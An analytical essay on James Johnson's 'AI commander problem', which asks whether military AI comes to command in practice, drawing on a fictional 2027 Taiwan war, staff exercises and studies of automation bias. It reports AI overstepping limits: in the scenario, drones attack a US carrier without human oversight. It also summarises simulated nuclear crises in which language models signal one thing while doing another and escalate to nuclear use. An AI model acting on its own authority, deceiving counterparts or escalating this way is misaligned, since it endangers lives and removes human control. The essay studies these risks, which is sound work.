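# James Johnson's AI commander problem

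## Johnson's argument that AI could become a commander in practice

The AI commander problem is the possibility that artificial intelligence, once armed forces use it in their decision-making, will come to act as a commander in practice without being appointed as one. James Johnson, a scholar of strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, named the problem. His peer-reviewed article *The AI Commander Problem* (Johnson, 2023) treats it as a set of ethical, political and psychological dilemmas. The article appeared online in the *Journal of Military Ethics* on 12 February 2023, with a 2022 cover date. A little over a year into the war in Ukraine, Johnson condensed the argument in *The Challenges of AI Command and Control*, a short piece for the European Leadership Network, a think tank that works on European security. It includes his thesis, its premises and a fictional war over Taiwan.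 His companion papers supply much of the theory behind the argument.

### Command, advice and two kinds of loop

Command and control means the authority to direct military forces and the process of directing them. A head of state exercises it when ordering an invasion, as does a ship's captain when opening fire. Software can take part in that process by controlling a weapon, such as a drone that finds and attacks targets. It can also support decisions by analysing information and recommending options, which a person may accept or reject. In military use, these options are often courses of action, which are alternative plans that a staff presents to its commander.

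People usually describe human control of weapons by the human's place in a "loop". A human in the loop must approve each engagement. A human on the loop monitors the system and can stop it. A human off the loop takes no part once the system is running. According to the Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity*, the US Army keeps a human in the loop whenever it uses autonomous systems, so that the decision remains the commander's. But this arrangement may not last. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) describes a likely drift in which success brings pressure for more automation, which turns the human into a supervisor and finally into a "killswitch operator".

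These terms fit advice rather badly. A commander who approves every strike is in the loop by definition, even if software selected which strikes the commander sees. *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare* (2025), which concerns defence against attempts to manipulate what people think, makes the same point that advice involves a good deal of steering and that a human's final say does not guarantee appropriate human control. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, go further and reject the popular standard of "meaningful human control" as inadequate for armed forces. They propose meaningful human command instead, though partly because they think the older standard holds back useful military AI, which is not Johnson's worry.

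Johnson writes about a different loop, the OODA loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force officer, described decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the results of each action feed the next round of observation. Many soldiers take the lesson to be that the side that completes the cycle faster wins. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that this popular version neglects orientation, the step in which experience, culture and judgement give information its meaning. Automating the loop means handing some or all of the four steps to software.

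### The thesis and its premises

Johnson writes in the summary that if armed forces automate that loop, AI will become "a de facto strategic actor in war". The key term is "de facto", because an AI commander holds no rank or legal authority but in effect makes or shapes decisions that belong to command.

Johnson bases this on three claims about the direction of military AI. First, the drive to merge AI with military capability is irreversible and exponential. Second, its effects on the people who fight are neither certain nor predetermined. Third, machines cannot reliably augment human command, let alone replace it, chiefly because, according to the OODA paper, they lack what Boyd meant by orientation.

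Without the claim about incapacity, an AI commander might be a welcome development that would perhaps raise legal difficulties but would not endanger anyone's judgement. The safeguards Johnson goes on to propose would have little point if the effects were not still open. The claim of irreversibility makes the AI commander a problem that people must live with rather than just a bad idea, but it has the least support. In the OODA paper, Johnson cites a US Department of Defense report on joint command and control, which proposes using AI to sense and make sense of the battlefield so that decisions come faster than an adversary's. He also cites researchers writing in the Chinese military's newspaper who expect AI to automate the loop for the command of autonomous weapons. These sources are good evidence of what both militaries want, but they do not establish that the militaries could never stop.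 Governments have renounced whole classes of weapon before, including biological weapons.

Johnson places himself between two schools. One expects computers to bring precision, speed and reliability, to make war safer and more humane, and to make up for human weakness in combat. *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* (Johnson, 2023) briefly quotes the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who was convinced that battlefield robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers. The opposing school holds that autonomous weapons lack common sense in novel situations and cannot bear moral responsibility for killing, so it wants the whole project abandoned.

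In the summary, Johnson grants merit to both the optimists and the abolitionists and says that the balance of benefit and risk depends on how AI is used and in what circumstances. His position is not quite midway between theirs. He agrees with the abolitionists that machines can't reliably support command, but he rules out their remedy by calling adoption irreversible. He shares with the optimists mostly the expectation that militaries will adopt the machines.

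### A fictional war over Taiwan in 2027

The summary illustrates the problem with an invented crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The events run as follows.

| What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, ailing and anxious about his legacy, invades Taiwan. | A human |
| Chinese stealth fighters and a swarm of semi-autonomous "Little Dragon" drones destroy Taiwan's air defences and command centres. A second swarm uses up and destroys most of the remaining missile defences. | Humans launch the operation; the division of labour within it is unstated |
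| Underwater drones on a reconnaissance mission warn the Little Dragons that a US carrier group poses an imminent threat. | Machines |
| The surviving swarm is low on battery power and out of range of Chinese command. The Little Dragons give the order to engage. | Machines, with no human input or oversight |
| The carrier USS Ronald Reagan detects torpedo drones behaving aggressively, lures them with decoys and tries to destroy them. The swarm cripples the carrier. | Machines on the Chinese side; unstated on the American side |
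| The Pentagon authorises a B-21 bomber to make a limited conventional strike on the Yulin naval base on Hainan, home of China's nuclear-armed submarines. | Humans |
| The bomber's AI co-pilot, "R2-D2", works from a list of pre-approved targets. It selects weapons and timing, and orders two escort drones to confuse Chinese air defences. The escorts wait for a green light to attack. | Mixed: the target list came first, and software plans the attack and orders the jamming |
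| Beijing takes the strike for an attack on its submarine deterrent and hits US forces and bases in Japan and Guam with conventional weapons. | Humans |
| China detonates a nuclear weapon at high altitude off Hawaii, as a signal. The electromagnetic pulse threatens unprotected electronics nearby. | Humans |

In this scenario, software makes only one strategically important decision alone, which is to engage the carrier group. Even that case is not entirely clear-cut, because the carrier tries to destroy the swarm pre-emptively before the swarm hits it. People order every major escalation after that, including the first use of a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The failure that Johnson says led to this outcome is one of human perception, and it could happen without AI. He argues that neither side understood the other's signals, red lines or ways of making decisions, so neither could convey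 that its actions were limited and meant to force de-escalation.

The rest of the story could be the same if a submarine captain out of radio contact, rather than the drones, had attacked the carrier group. A defender of Johnson could fairly reply that the captain holds a commission, may grasp what crippling an American carrier would mean, and can answer for the attack afterwards, whereas the drones have no rank and nobody to answer for them. But the scenario doesn't show that a captain would have held fire. It assumes the difference in judgement that the claim about machine incapacity has to establish.

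The scenario therefore supports a narrower claim than the thesis, which is that a machine could start a crisis that people then make worse. The swarm does fit the label "strategic actor" rather well in one respect, because Washington answers its attack as it would answer one that Beijing had ordered. This can happen even if the drones have no intentions of their own, as long as the adversary cannot tell, or does not care, who gave the order.

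The central step is plausible. The Taipei Times (2024) reported a claim by China's military that dozens of aerial drones had "self-healed" after jamming cut their communications. An official documentary described them regrouping, switching to self-guidance and completing a search-and-destroy mission unaided. The military was promoting its own equipment, however, and finishing an attack already under way is a smaller step than choosing to engage a carrier group. Still, jamming gives militaries a reason to pursue autonomy. According to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, jamming and false GPS signals have made drones less effective in Ukraine since late summer 2024, which is likely to make fully autonomous weapons more urgent because they don't need a communications link. According to the same analysis, the United States is unlikely to use such weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan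 because of the risk of escalation, and senior policymakers will probably limit autonomous systems to jobs such as intelligence collection and smart mines. Leaders can evidently see the danger that Johnson describes and hold back because of it, but it is harder to say whether Beijing would do the same.

An invented crisis cannot establish how AI systems would actually decide. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of advanced AI models in simulated nuclear crises, criticises a group of earlier works, including Johnson's 2023 writing on nuclear deterrence, for theorising about machine reasoning without data on real machine decisions. The same criticism applies to the Little Dragons, which attack because their author wrote them that way.

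### Dehumanisation and the drone pilots

After the scenario, Johnson turns to three psychological topics: the dehumanisation of war, the cognitive biases that lead people to rely on machines, and the hope of coding ethics into weapons. Dehumanisation bears most directly on the idea of an AI commander. Johnson reports a fast-growing view that humans will soon be the weak point in high-technology war and that intelligent machines will soon be able to operate without them. He argues that this view, taken to its conclusion, leads to a de facto AI commander, with killing and the responsibility for it outsourced to machines. He leaves open whether offloading hard moral decisions in this way is immoral or defensible as military necessity.

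He then criticises an argument on his own side. Opponents of autonomous weapons often object that machines kill without feeling. Johnson calls this argument "empirically flawed" because human emotion in war is more complicated than it assumes. His evidence is drone warfare. Pilots, he writes, often form deep emotional bonds with their targets, and many suffer long-term psychological harm like that of traditional combat. Observers had expected them to treat combat as a video game because they kill through a screen.

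The summary gives no source for the claim about pilots. Johnson repeats the claim almost word for word in the paper on AI faces, where he cites a review by Saini, Raju and Chail, *Cry in the sky* (2021). The review is weak support for so firm a claim. It is non-systematic, and its abstract lists post-traumatic stress, exhaustion and "emotional disengagement", which is close to the opposite of a deep bond, among the problems that drone operators are more likely to suffer.

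Better evidence for closeness comes from a book by Wayne Phelps, a retired US Marine officer, which The Intercept (2021) described as based on hundreds of interviews with operators who had carried out strikes. The operators often followed a target for long periods, sometimes several months, and came to know the person's habits and personality. This is a kind of intimacy, but not necessarily attachment.

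Findings on lasting harm are mixed. Wallace and Costello (2017), in *Eye in the sky*, found strong support in the literature for ordinary occupational strains, such as long working hours, as a cause of poor mental health, so an operator can suffer badly without any bond to a target. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, report that some studies find post-traumatic stress to be as common among drone operators as among certain combat troops, or more so. But they also cite a large study of US Army operators with an incidence of 8.2% within 24 months, against a typical 10% to 18% among deployed combat troops. They caution that the lower figure could reflect stigma, or a diagnostic rule that requires direct exposure to danger, as well as real protection. Their most useful finding for Johnson is that operators who launch strikes show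 significantly more guilt, shame and brooding after missions than those who only watch, which suggests that killing at a distance does weigh on the people who do it. Formal rates of post-traumatic stress may not differ much between the two groups, however.

Even if Johnson is right about drone pilots, his claim supports less than he wants. The pilots' distress shows that people can still have moral feelings when they kill from a distance, but it isn't evidence about a system with no person at the trigger. If anything, it helps opponents of autonomous weapons, because it suggests that replacing the pilot would remove real moral feeling. The distress also doesn't answer a version of the objection that concerns the people being targeted. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz place autonomous weapons within the long history of systematic killing and argue that the dehumanisation of their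 human targets is real, which they treat as a matter of moral status. Johnson himself warns, in the paper on AI faces, that warfighters whom technology draws further from the battlefield may learn to see the enemy as objects without worth.

### Who or what makes the "conscious choice"

Early in the summary, Johnson's thesis is that AI becomes a strategic actor "either by conscious choice or perhaps inadvertently". By the end, it does so "either unwittingly or more likely by conscious choice". The emphasis shifts considerably between the two versions, and Johnson doesn't say in either whose choice he means, though grammatically it is the AI's.

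Taken literally, this means that the machine forms the aim of commanding and acts on it. Little else in Johnson's work supports this reading. The OODA paper confines its argument to "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. A general intelligence that could complete the whole loop without people and outwit any human opponent appears only near the end, as a conceptual possibility. In the paper on AI faces, Johnson calls it highly speculative that machines will ever have the kind of agency that would make them culpable, and he warns that attributing human traits to them risks crediting them with agency they lack. Given these views, he can hardly mean that a drone swarm decides to become a general.

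A more natural reading is that governments and commanders knowingly delegate decisions to machines, for speed or because the enemy is jamming their communications. The Taiwan scenario fits this reading best. Somebody in Beijing must have accepted drones that could open fire after losing contact, but nobody there chose the most important consequence, an attack on an American carrier group. Still, if delegation were the whole problem, "AI commander" would be a dramatic name for the familiar mistake of giving a subordinate too much latitude, and a state could avoid it by keeping a human in the loop.

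The last possibility is that AI gains influence over decisions without gaining authority. A person still makes every decision, but the machine determines what information that person has to work with. In the OODA paper, Johnson expects the line between machine prediction and human judgement to blur. He asks how much more human agency is involved when a person decides to use force based on data an algorithm has mined and interpreted than when a machine acts alone. He then draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a system has power over a decision-maker's "cognitive intake" if it selects what that person sees without disclosing what it left out.

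Johnson's argument needs this reading. It is the only one of the three on which an AI can become a commander without any human or machine having chosen that outcome, and the only one on which keeping a human in the loop does not settle the question. On this reading, the bomber's AI co-pilot, a minor character in the story, is a better example than the swarm because it turns an approved list of targets into a finished plan of attack. Whoever gives the final approval has the authority but may know little about the plans the software rejected. The argument then depends on how far commanders defer to what a machine shows them, which a fictional war cannot establish.

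Johnson's later work moves in this direction. The abstract of *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* is about decision-support systems, and locates the danger in over-reliance on machine outputs and the loss of human moral agency. *The AI Commander* (Johnson, 2024), a 230-page book from Oxford University Press, develops the original argument at greater length. Its opening chapter carries the article's title, and later chapters cover the human tendency to see minds in machines, the relations between generals and junior officers, and nuclear brinkmanship. The publisher's description restores the even-handed wording, "either by conscious choice or inadvertently", and adds a stronger idea, that autonomous weapons might become the "owners" of strategic decisions. Independent scholarly reviews are hard to find, but the publisher prints endorsements from the nuclear scholar Andrew Futter,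 two retired generals and Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons. Scharre restates the book's position that AI agents will become strategic actors in war and that they are no replacement for human judgement in command.

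## Whether a machine can exercise command judgement

Johnson's view that machines cannot replace human judgement in command depends on his account of that judgement, which he sets out most fully in the OODA paper. He accepts there that automation helps when information is good and decisions are fairly predictable, but he claims that command in war seldom meets either condition.

### Orientation and an enemy who reacts

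In Johnson's reading of Boyd's loop, orientation shapes the other three steps (observing, deciding and acting) and changes with their results. He thinks that treating the loop as a sequence, in which software can observe and people decide, misreads Boyd. Two officers may watch the same column of trucks leave a town and, because their orientations differ, one sees a retreat while the other, who has fought this enemy before, sees a feint. A program that counts the trucks has no orientation, so on Johnson's account the count means little until a person interprets it.

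Johnson takes much of the rest from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. Clausewitz called the accidents and confusion that spoil plans "friction". He also wrote that war differs from work on inanimate matter because "the will is directed at an animate object that reacts". An enemy who learns what you expect will do something else. A commander copes with this through "military genius", which Johnson equates with the understanding of context that orientation provides. Machine learning finds patterns in past cases, and its predictions get worse where cases are few or misleading. Nuclear war is the extreme example, since a system would have to learn about it from simulations made by people who have never seen a nuclear war.

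*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells an apocryphal story that makes a similar point. Officials feed a computer their data on the Vietnam War, ask when they will win and leave for the weekend. On Monday they find a card that reads, "You won in 1965." The data presumably covered what was easy to count, which left out the enemy's willingness to keep fighting.

Some of these arguments prove less than Johnson wants. A reacting enemy makes war unpredictable for every commander, human or not. Clausewitz's remark is about the opponent, but Johnson applies it to whoever is fighting that opponent when he argues that "inanimate" machines cannot predict outcomes in human surroundings. He admits that human decisions in war are far from perfect and says only that experience, culture, emotion and luck give people "a sporting chance". This compares people with machines,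 but he offers no test in which both face the same unfamiliar situation. His point about scarce data is stronger, provided that people can reason well from few cases in a way that machines cannot.

### The kind of inference that command needs

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen, of the University of Leicester, argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) that machine learning cannot supply the judgement that command requires. Command, they say, depends on abduction (inferring the best explanation from incomplete facts), whereas machine learning works by induction (generalising from past cases). They hold that induction cannot replace abduction, so more data or computing power will not solve the problem.

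A case that Johnson also cites illustrates abduction. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had no record of earlier nuclear attacks to generalise from, but he could ask what would best explain the report. A real first strike would probably involve hundreds of missiles, and the system was new, so a fault explained the report better than an attack did. Petrov correctly judged the alarm false.

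Hunter and Bowen move rather quickly from how a system learns to what it can do afterwards. Training fits a model to past data, which is induction, but one has to test whether the trained model can then find a good explanation for a strange set of facts. Petrov's inference also drew on what he had learned about American strategy and new equipment. Nobody programmed most of what machine-learning systems do, so a defender of Hunter and Bowen could not settle the matter by arguing that nobody knows how to program the step at which a new hypothesis occurs to someone.

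Hunter and Bowen call undecidability the biggest obstacle. Mathematicians have proved that, for certain kinds of question, no single procedure always gives the right answer. Hunter and Bowen cite a proof that the card game Magic: The Gathering is complex enough to raise such questions, and war is surely no simpler. However, the proof rules out only a method that works in every possible case. Generals have no such method either, and people play Magic well without one.

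If Hunter and Bowen are right, a competent AI commander is impossible, but Johnson's problem arises as long as armed forces rely on one, competent or not. Hunter and Bowen believe that many defence and government leaders already hold a false view of both AI and war. Their argument therefore implies that relying on an AI commander would be more dangerous. The worst case is a system that does well in exercises, which tend to repeat familiar situations, and fails in the first week of a real war. An army that tested its systems on unfamiliar problems might discover this weakness in time and decide not to rely on the system.

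### Plans that a commander would reject

The philosopher Thomas Simpson comes close to the opposite view in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game put a stone where experts had learned not to put one. Fan Hui, the European champion, at first thought it was a bad move. AlphaGo estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance that a human would play it. The move turned out to connect the stones already on the board, and later commentators treated it as the one that won the game.

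Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance". The experts neither foresaw the move nor recognised its value once they had seen it. He attributes it partly to practice, because AlphaGo had played itself thousands of times and could keep kinds of move that people had dismissed. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, played itself 4.9 million times and beat the original by 100 games to none. He also attributes it to the goal DeepMind set for AlphaGo, which was to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin. It would therefore choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a crushing one.

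AlphaGo's move 37 shows that machine learning can reach a plan outside human experience, and that habit may keep the experts who judge such a plan from seeing its merit. This counts against the view that a system trained on the past cannot produce anything new. William Barry and Blair Wilcox make roughly that claim in the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* (2025) about generative AI, which is not built like AlphaGo. They argue that the design of generative models inhibits novel recommendations in unforeseen circumstances.

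Simpson expects the same of software that recommends courses of action, and thinks its greatest advantage may lie in plans that look wrong. In his example, a system recommends sending a main battle tank into a town, where a commander would normally send infantry on foot because tanks there are vulnerable to enemy infantry. The system may have calculated that hardly any enemy infantry are nearby and that a tank could drive the enemy out of unfinished positions near a vital bridge, but the commander may see only the recommendation.

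If she overrules the machine's advice, she can defend her decision by the accepted standards of her profession, but she may give up a decisive advantage. If she accepts it, she stakes her objective and the tank crew's lives on reasoning she can't inspect. She also moves risk from some of her soldiers to others, who may never know that she did so on a machine's advice.

Training with the system will help her less than she might expect. Simpson argues that this is because an exercise does not include the real enemy, who will adapt. Training also teaches her mainly how reliable the system is overall. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of its 100 recommendations in training worked. If 90 of the 100 were plans her staff might have produced anyway, and 86 of those worked, then only 4 of the 10 surprising plans did. A system that is right 90% of the time would then be wrong in most of the cases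 where she actually has to choose. An army could keep a separate record of surprising plans, but it would be short. It would help her more if the system showed what its plan depends on, because she could then send a drone to look for enemy infantry before committing the tank, if there is time.

Go is also easier for machines than war in one respect, because its rules are fixed and known. A program can practise the real game by playing itself, but in simulated wars it practises whatever its designers put into the simulation. Simpson reports that an AI pilot beat a human 5–0 in simulated dogfights, partly by firing head-on, which human pilots avoid as too dangerous. Hunter and Bowen cite other scholars' doubts about those dogfights, because a simpler threat fooled the AI once it was used to complex ones. They also point out that a person beat a Go program in 2023.

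Gerras and Hill nevertheless argued in *Meat Versus Machines* (2018) that military AI would surpass even the most experienced commanders. Military writers call a team in which a person directs the machines a centaur, after the creature with a human head on an animal's body. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke expect machines' advantages to lead instead to minotaurs, in which the machine is the head and directs human fighters. They give moral reasons for accepting this.

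Simpson makes a strong moral case for following the machine by comparing command with medicine. A patient may refuse a machine's treatment because no one can explain it, and accept a worse outcome, since the risk is the patient's own. But a commander who insists on a plan she understands imposes the extra risk on soldiers who have to obey her. Simpson concludes that she has a duty to follow the machine's plan if it achieves the objective better and at less risk, and her military knows this. Her military can know this only if somebody has shown that the machine's surprising plans are better in war, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 falls far short of that.

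### Staff exercises and British interviews

In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which military planners used a language model. The tool was Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

One was a Pacific wargame for theatre army staff. The organisers at first discouraged a team from using Donovan, and when they relented, the team immediately asked it for solutions. Its plan looked valid, but thirty minutes into the game the players realised that it ignored resource limits. One player still defended the plan because the machine had approved it. The team adjusted late and nearly lost.

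In the other exercise, students on a course for army strategists had to draft an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Donovan's first recommendation was far more aggressive than the policy they finally proposed. The facilitator remarked that nobody had considered Taiwan, and that students had been leaving it out since it faded from the news. Donovan had not raised it either. Wilcox and Metcalf read the model's omission as a failure of abduction, because it had no pattern that would lead it to Taiwan, which neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned.

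That reading is hard to accept because the students, who are presumably capable of abduction, missed Taiwan too. Taiwan is also among the most common subjects in writing about a conflict between the United States and China, so a lack of past data can't explain the omission. The facilitator seems to have spotted the gap by comparing these students with earlier ones, which is induction. The exercises are better evidence that a model from 2024 could plan badly, and that officers did not always catch it quickly. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call the evidence anecdotal.

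They have kept to their conclusion after many more wargames. On a podcast from the college's online journal, War Room (2026), they grant that AI excels at the "science of control", meaning the procedures and information systems that support a commander, but deny that it can master the "art of command". US Army doctrine includes both judgement and the ability to inspire soldiers in that art, but a machine that could not inspire soldiers might still have good judgement.

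The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), a study of British command, drew on existing literature and interviews with defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI. The researchers list technological limits, legal accountability and the involvement of private companies among the main difficulties. They expect AI to increase agility and visibility and to reshape command posts and military identity, though not in a linear way. The study gathers informed opinion about adoption and doesn't measure how well a machine would plan against a person. Meanwhile, the British Army is adopting AI. According to *Soldier* magazine's *Underground op at Charing Cross* (2026), an Army headquarters ran an exercise with Asgard, an AI system for managing the battlefield and finding targets. The exercise assumed that the side that decides fastest will survive,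 which is the popular version of Boyd that Johnson objects to.

Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that AI systems for command redistribute thinking across a network of people and machines and do not simply speed up the old process. A system could then take over part of the commander's judgement, such as deciding which reports matter, without being able to do the rest. A headquarters that works this way may never ask whether a machine can do a commander's whole job.

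### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested machine judgement more directly. In *AI Arms and Influence*, he had three language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played each other six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side responsible that it was an accident.

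The models' results depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. The win records below exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Won–lost, no deadline | Won–lost, deadline | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | Twice, both through simulated accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | Once, by choice |

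Parts of this count against Johnson, because a human strategist who played as Claude did would get credit for reading the enemy. Without a deadline, Claude's predictions missed by an average of 85 points on a scale up to 1,000. At low stakes its actions matched its signals 84% of the time, which built trust. At higher stakes it usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents never adjusted.

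The models' failures are just as relevant. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that its rivals learned to ignore it. In games with a fixed final turn, it escalated to extreme nuclear options as defeat approached, and it won most of them. Its opponents had often noticed the danger but still predicted restraint. In one game, Claude was close to total victory but mistook GPT-5.2's earlier caution for weakness, and lost when GPT-5.2 suddenly threatened a strategic nuclear attack.

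Johnson thinks machines cannot judge when to step back from the brink, and the models rarely did so. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession in any of the 21 games, however badly it was losing. When the models de-escalated, they only became less violent.

Johnson also treats metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, as something that sets people apart. Payne's models assessed themselves, sometimes accurately, although the simulation required it on every turn. These assessments seldom changed what the models did. GPT-5.2 wrote that its awareness was "not yet translating into strong corrective mechanisms" and carried on as before. Claude noted that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation and threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn.

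These games are a poor basis for forecasting. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details. He also gave the leaders personalities, one of them risk-tolerant, and no people played the same games for comparison. People may also use nuclear weapons more freely in a game than in life. Payne does cite an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, who compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive.

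### From narrow systems to agents

Johnson wrote about narrow AI, and his examples were facial recognition, navigation and digital assistants. He described algorithms as static, defined in advance and cut off from their surroundings. Hunter and Bowen added in a note that general AI existed only in science fiction. General-purpose models now reason about almost any subject and carry out long tasks as agents with little supervision. They don't fit Johnson's description, whether or not they count as general AI in Hunter and Bowen's sense.

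Some of the case against machine judgement depends on that description and fails with it. It is no longer credible that software can only handle tasks with predefined limits, or that it cannot reason about what an opponent believes. The argument from abduction now supports only a doubt about how reliably models explain unfamiliar facts.

The shortage of real experience is still a problem. *IFPV* (2026) describes language-model agents that write operational plans within limits on space and resources, which Donovan failed to do. The system then tests each plan against a simulated opponent that fights back, which partly reproduces Clausewitz's reacting enemy. But the simulation covers movement, weapon ranges, suppression and damage, so the opponent can't surprise a planner by changing allies or refusing to negotiate.

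Greater ability also doesn't settle what a commander should be trying to achieve. AlphaGo's designers could tell it to maximise the chance of winning because Go defines a win. Simpson himself warns that the same design choice would be highly consequential in an open-ended, real situation. Before a system can plan, somebody must decide how many soldiers a bridge is worth, and whether a narrow victory that leaves the enemy's government standing is better than a complete one that might provoke a nuclear strike. If no commander decides, the people who set the system's goals will have decided already, perhaps without realising it.

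## Whether commanders keep control when AI advises them

Johnson worries that commanders will stop rejecting a machine's plans, even though they always have the formal power to, or that little will be left to decide by the time a plan reaches them. In the OODA paper, he expects the line between prediction and judgement to blur. Something as small as a display setting can start that blurring.

Suppose software predicts how likely each vehicle on a road is to carry ammunition. Whether an 80% chance justifies an attack close to a village is a judgement, because it depends on how much the ammunition matters and how many villagers might die. But if the software displays only the vehicles above 80%, whoever chose that threshold has already made part of the judgement, and the commander may not know the threshold exists.

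### How advice could turn into command

Johnson expects several pressures to blur the line between advice and decision. People under stress let machines think for them, and states that fear a rival's head start push their forces to automate. In one of his examples, NATO's Allied Command Transformation was working with a Johns Hopkins University team on a digital assistant that would decide which casualties should get care first when resources are short. A medic could formally treat its ranking as advice, but Johnson asks whether soldiers in an intense situation would defer to it even if the facts on the ground suggested otherwise.

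Johnson also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in a tightly coupled system, each step sets off the next so quickly that people have little chance to intervene when something goes wrong. A university is loosely coupled, since staff usually have days to fix a mistake in the timetable. Perrow worried most about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Their complexity requires people on the spot who can deal with surprises, but their tight coupling requires central control that can respond at once, and an organisation can't easily have both.

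Johnson counts machine-learning systems as tightly coupled. That fits a drone swarm, but a commander can wait an hour before acting on a recommended plan. The recommendation becomes part of a tightly coupled system only when a headquarters organizes its work so that it must act within minutes. People choose to work that way and could stop, although stopping may put them at a disadvantage against an enemy who works faster.

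Johnson thinks it would do little good to let AI advise only on small decisions, because tactical decisions "invariably have strategic effects". "Invariably" is too strong, since most choices about which truck to hit change nothing beyond the battlefield. But his conclusion still holds if a few have wider effects, because nobody can reliably identify those beforehand. Even if AI is kept out of strategy, one wrong entry in a list of a thousand targets could be disastrous.

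Johnson himself calls this a slippery slope argument. It therefore needs evidence that people really do slide, and for that he turns to psychology.

### Sunk costs, moral credit and anthropomorphism

In his summary for the European Leadership Network, Johnson writes that leaders may be more willing to use a capability simply because they have spent time and resources on it, and so may wrongly conclude that war is necessary. He calls this the "Einstellung effect". Psychologists use the term differently, to mean fixation on a familiar solution. For example, people who have solved several puzzles by a long method often use it again on a puzzle with a much shorter solution.

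Johnson describes something closer to the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people persist with something because of what they have already spent on it. The fallacy applies to aircraft carriers as much as to software, so it gives no special reason to worry about AI. The real Einstellung effect would suit his argument better, since a staff that has planned ten operations with one system may well use it for an eleventh that it doesn't fit.

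He also claims that decision-makers credit the latest military technology with moral merit without reflection. A commander who thinks of AI targeting as the humane option might check its targets less carefully. The summary gives no evidence for this claim, and the attitudes of future officers are mixed. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) surveyed cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with young members of the public. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. But the cadets were much less likely than the public to call AI sinister.

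Johnson discusses anthropomorphism more fully in the paper on AI faces, where he gives three causes identified by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues. People know far more about other people than about machines, so they explain a machine's behaviour in human terms. They are more likely to do this when they badly need to understand or predict what it will do. Lonely people also tend to treat objects as companions. Soldiers who depend on opaque software far from home could easily meet all three conditions. But Johnson admits that the evidence that anthropomorphism leads to riskier behaviour or accidents is anecdotal.

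Johnson is less careful in the summary, where he suggests that people who humanise machines may treat them as a replacement for "vigilant information-seeking". Psychologists use almost the same phrase to define automation bias, which is relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Humanising a machine and relying on it too much can occur separately, since a driver can follow a satnav down a closed road without imagining that it has a mind.

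### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues also tested how people act on advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets did an exercise that 702 members of the public, from nine countries, had done in 2022. The researchers kept only members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university, to match the cadets.

After some practice, each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right. To measure automation bias and algorithm aversion (rejecting a machine's advice even when it is sound), they used only the five easier rounds, when people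 could check their answer against a guide.

| AI advice, easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The predicted rates are about twice the raw ones because they come from a statistical model that uses only the rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong. The raw figures appear to cover every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could make the mistake of giving up their own answer for a wrong one. If roughly half of the cadets' 516 rounds had wrong advice, their 20 errors come to about 8% of the rounds with wrong advice. The same calculation gives 18% for the public.

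The same arithmetic casts doubt on the figures for algorithm aversion. If only half of the advice was right, 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down correct advice almost nine times in ten, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes everyone who kept their first answer, even if it already agreed with the advice. That would have happened often, since the cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups discounted good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, but concede that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

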